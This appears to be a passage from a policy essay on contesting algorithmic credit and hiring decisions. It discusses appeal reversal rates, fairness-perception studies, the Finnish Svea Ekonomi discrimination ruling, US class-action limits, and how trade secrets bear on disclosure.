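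The main problem for a policy owner is that a reversal rate doesn't show which features drove the reversed decisions. Medicare Advantage insurers don't even have to report appeal outcomes by type of service, or their reasons for reversing a decision. A lender could do better by logging which features counted most in each refusal. If its reviewers reversed 40% of the refusals based mainly on length of credit history and 10% of the others, the board would have good reason to look at that feature, though the cause might be incomplete credit files rather than the feature's role.

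A low reversal rate does not show that the roles were well chosen. Reviewers who apply the existing roles will uphold every refusal that follows from a badly chosen role, as long as the data are correct, so even the worst role assignment in a model could produce no successful appeals.

### Does a right to contest make decisions seem fairer?

For the 2023 paper *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people loan decisions made by an algorithm. They varied whether the procedure included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Participants rated the procedure as fairer when it included a way to contest the result, and they felt better informed when it included explanations. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

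In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. Human oversight may therefore matter more to people in a review than in the original decision, although the two studies' questions differed.

Both studies used hypothetical decisions and measured what people thought of the procedure. An organisation could make its process seem much fairer with an appeals form that never changes a feature's role. Surveys showing that applicants are satisfied are therefore poor evidence that the organisation's role assignments are sound.

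### Acting together

An applicant sees only their own refusal, but a group may have the money and evidence to ask how the model treats everyone. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and member states may let such organisations act without this authorisation. Individuals' requests for their own data can supply the evidence. Turki (2026) notes in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers.

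Equality bodies are public agencies that deal with discrimination, and some can bring cases themselves. In 2015, a man in Finland applied for credit to buy goods online, and the company Svea Ekonomi refused him. Its scoring used his sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. He had a clean payment record and would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

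Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the country's discrimination tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal prohibited the company from continuing the practice, on pain of a conditional fine of €100,000. One man's refusal led to a ruling that covered later applicants. The case was unusually easy on the merits because three of the four features were protected attributes. If the company had used only place of residence, the tribunal would have had to examine whether it was a proxy for language.

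US credit and housing laws let people sue, individually or as a class. The credit statute caps punitive damages in a class action at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, so a large lender may face little financial risk beyond compensating people for their actual losses. Evidence is also hard to get in disparate-impact suits. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse a hiring-software company of discrimination. Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026), which reprints a law paper's abstract, mentions a 2026 ruling in that case that narrowed the applicants' access to the company's own bias tests.

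### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

One role challenge can settle a question for many people. Organisations can still object to the work involved, since each challenge may require new analysis, a board meeting and a retrained model. But individual appeals can take more time in total. Suppose a lender refused 400 applicants under 25 between January and March, and that an individual appeal takes it one hour and a role challenge takes 150 hours. If all 400 appealed, the lender would spend 400 hours, and most applicants would lose because their files were correct.

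However, if people appealed at the Medicare Advantage rate, the lender would spend only 46 hours on 46 appeals. It would save time by waiting for individual complaints, even though a role challenge would do far more for applicants. Lenders therefore can't be expected to offer role challenges just because they are efficient. A procedure can limit the time these challenges take by combining those about the same feature and requiring new evidence before the board reconsiders one.

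Gaming is a reasonable worry for some features. If a lender disclosed that giving a telephone number earns points, applicants would all give one, and the feature would stop predicting anything. But applicants can't acquire 20 years of credit history in response to a disclosure, and other features, such as a borrower's debts, change only when the risk does. The feature dictionary in the 2026 protocol already records whether people can manipulate each feature, so a lender could publish full details by default and withhold the scoring rule only for features that are easy to fake. Gaming is a stronger objection in fraud detection, where people may be trying to avoid notice, but an independent reviewer could examine those features in private.

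Companies also say that their models are trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that this can limit what an applicant sees, but held that a data protection authority or a court must decide the limit. The company must give the disputed information to that authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court of Justice also held that EU law doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

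A challenger will still struggle to argue about information she can't see. She usually needs only a list of features, their roles and the recorded reasons, which doesn't reveal the whole formula the company wants to protect. If the dispute is about the formula itself, a board could borrow a procedure from EU trade-secret lawsuits. Judges in those cases can restrict who sees a confidential document, but they must let at least one person from each side see it, along with that side's lawyers.
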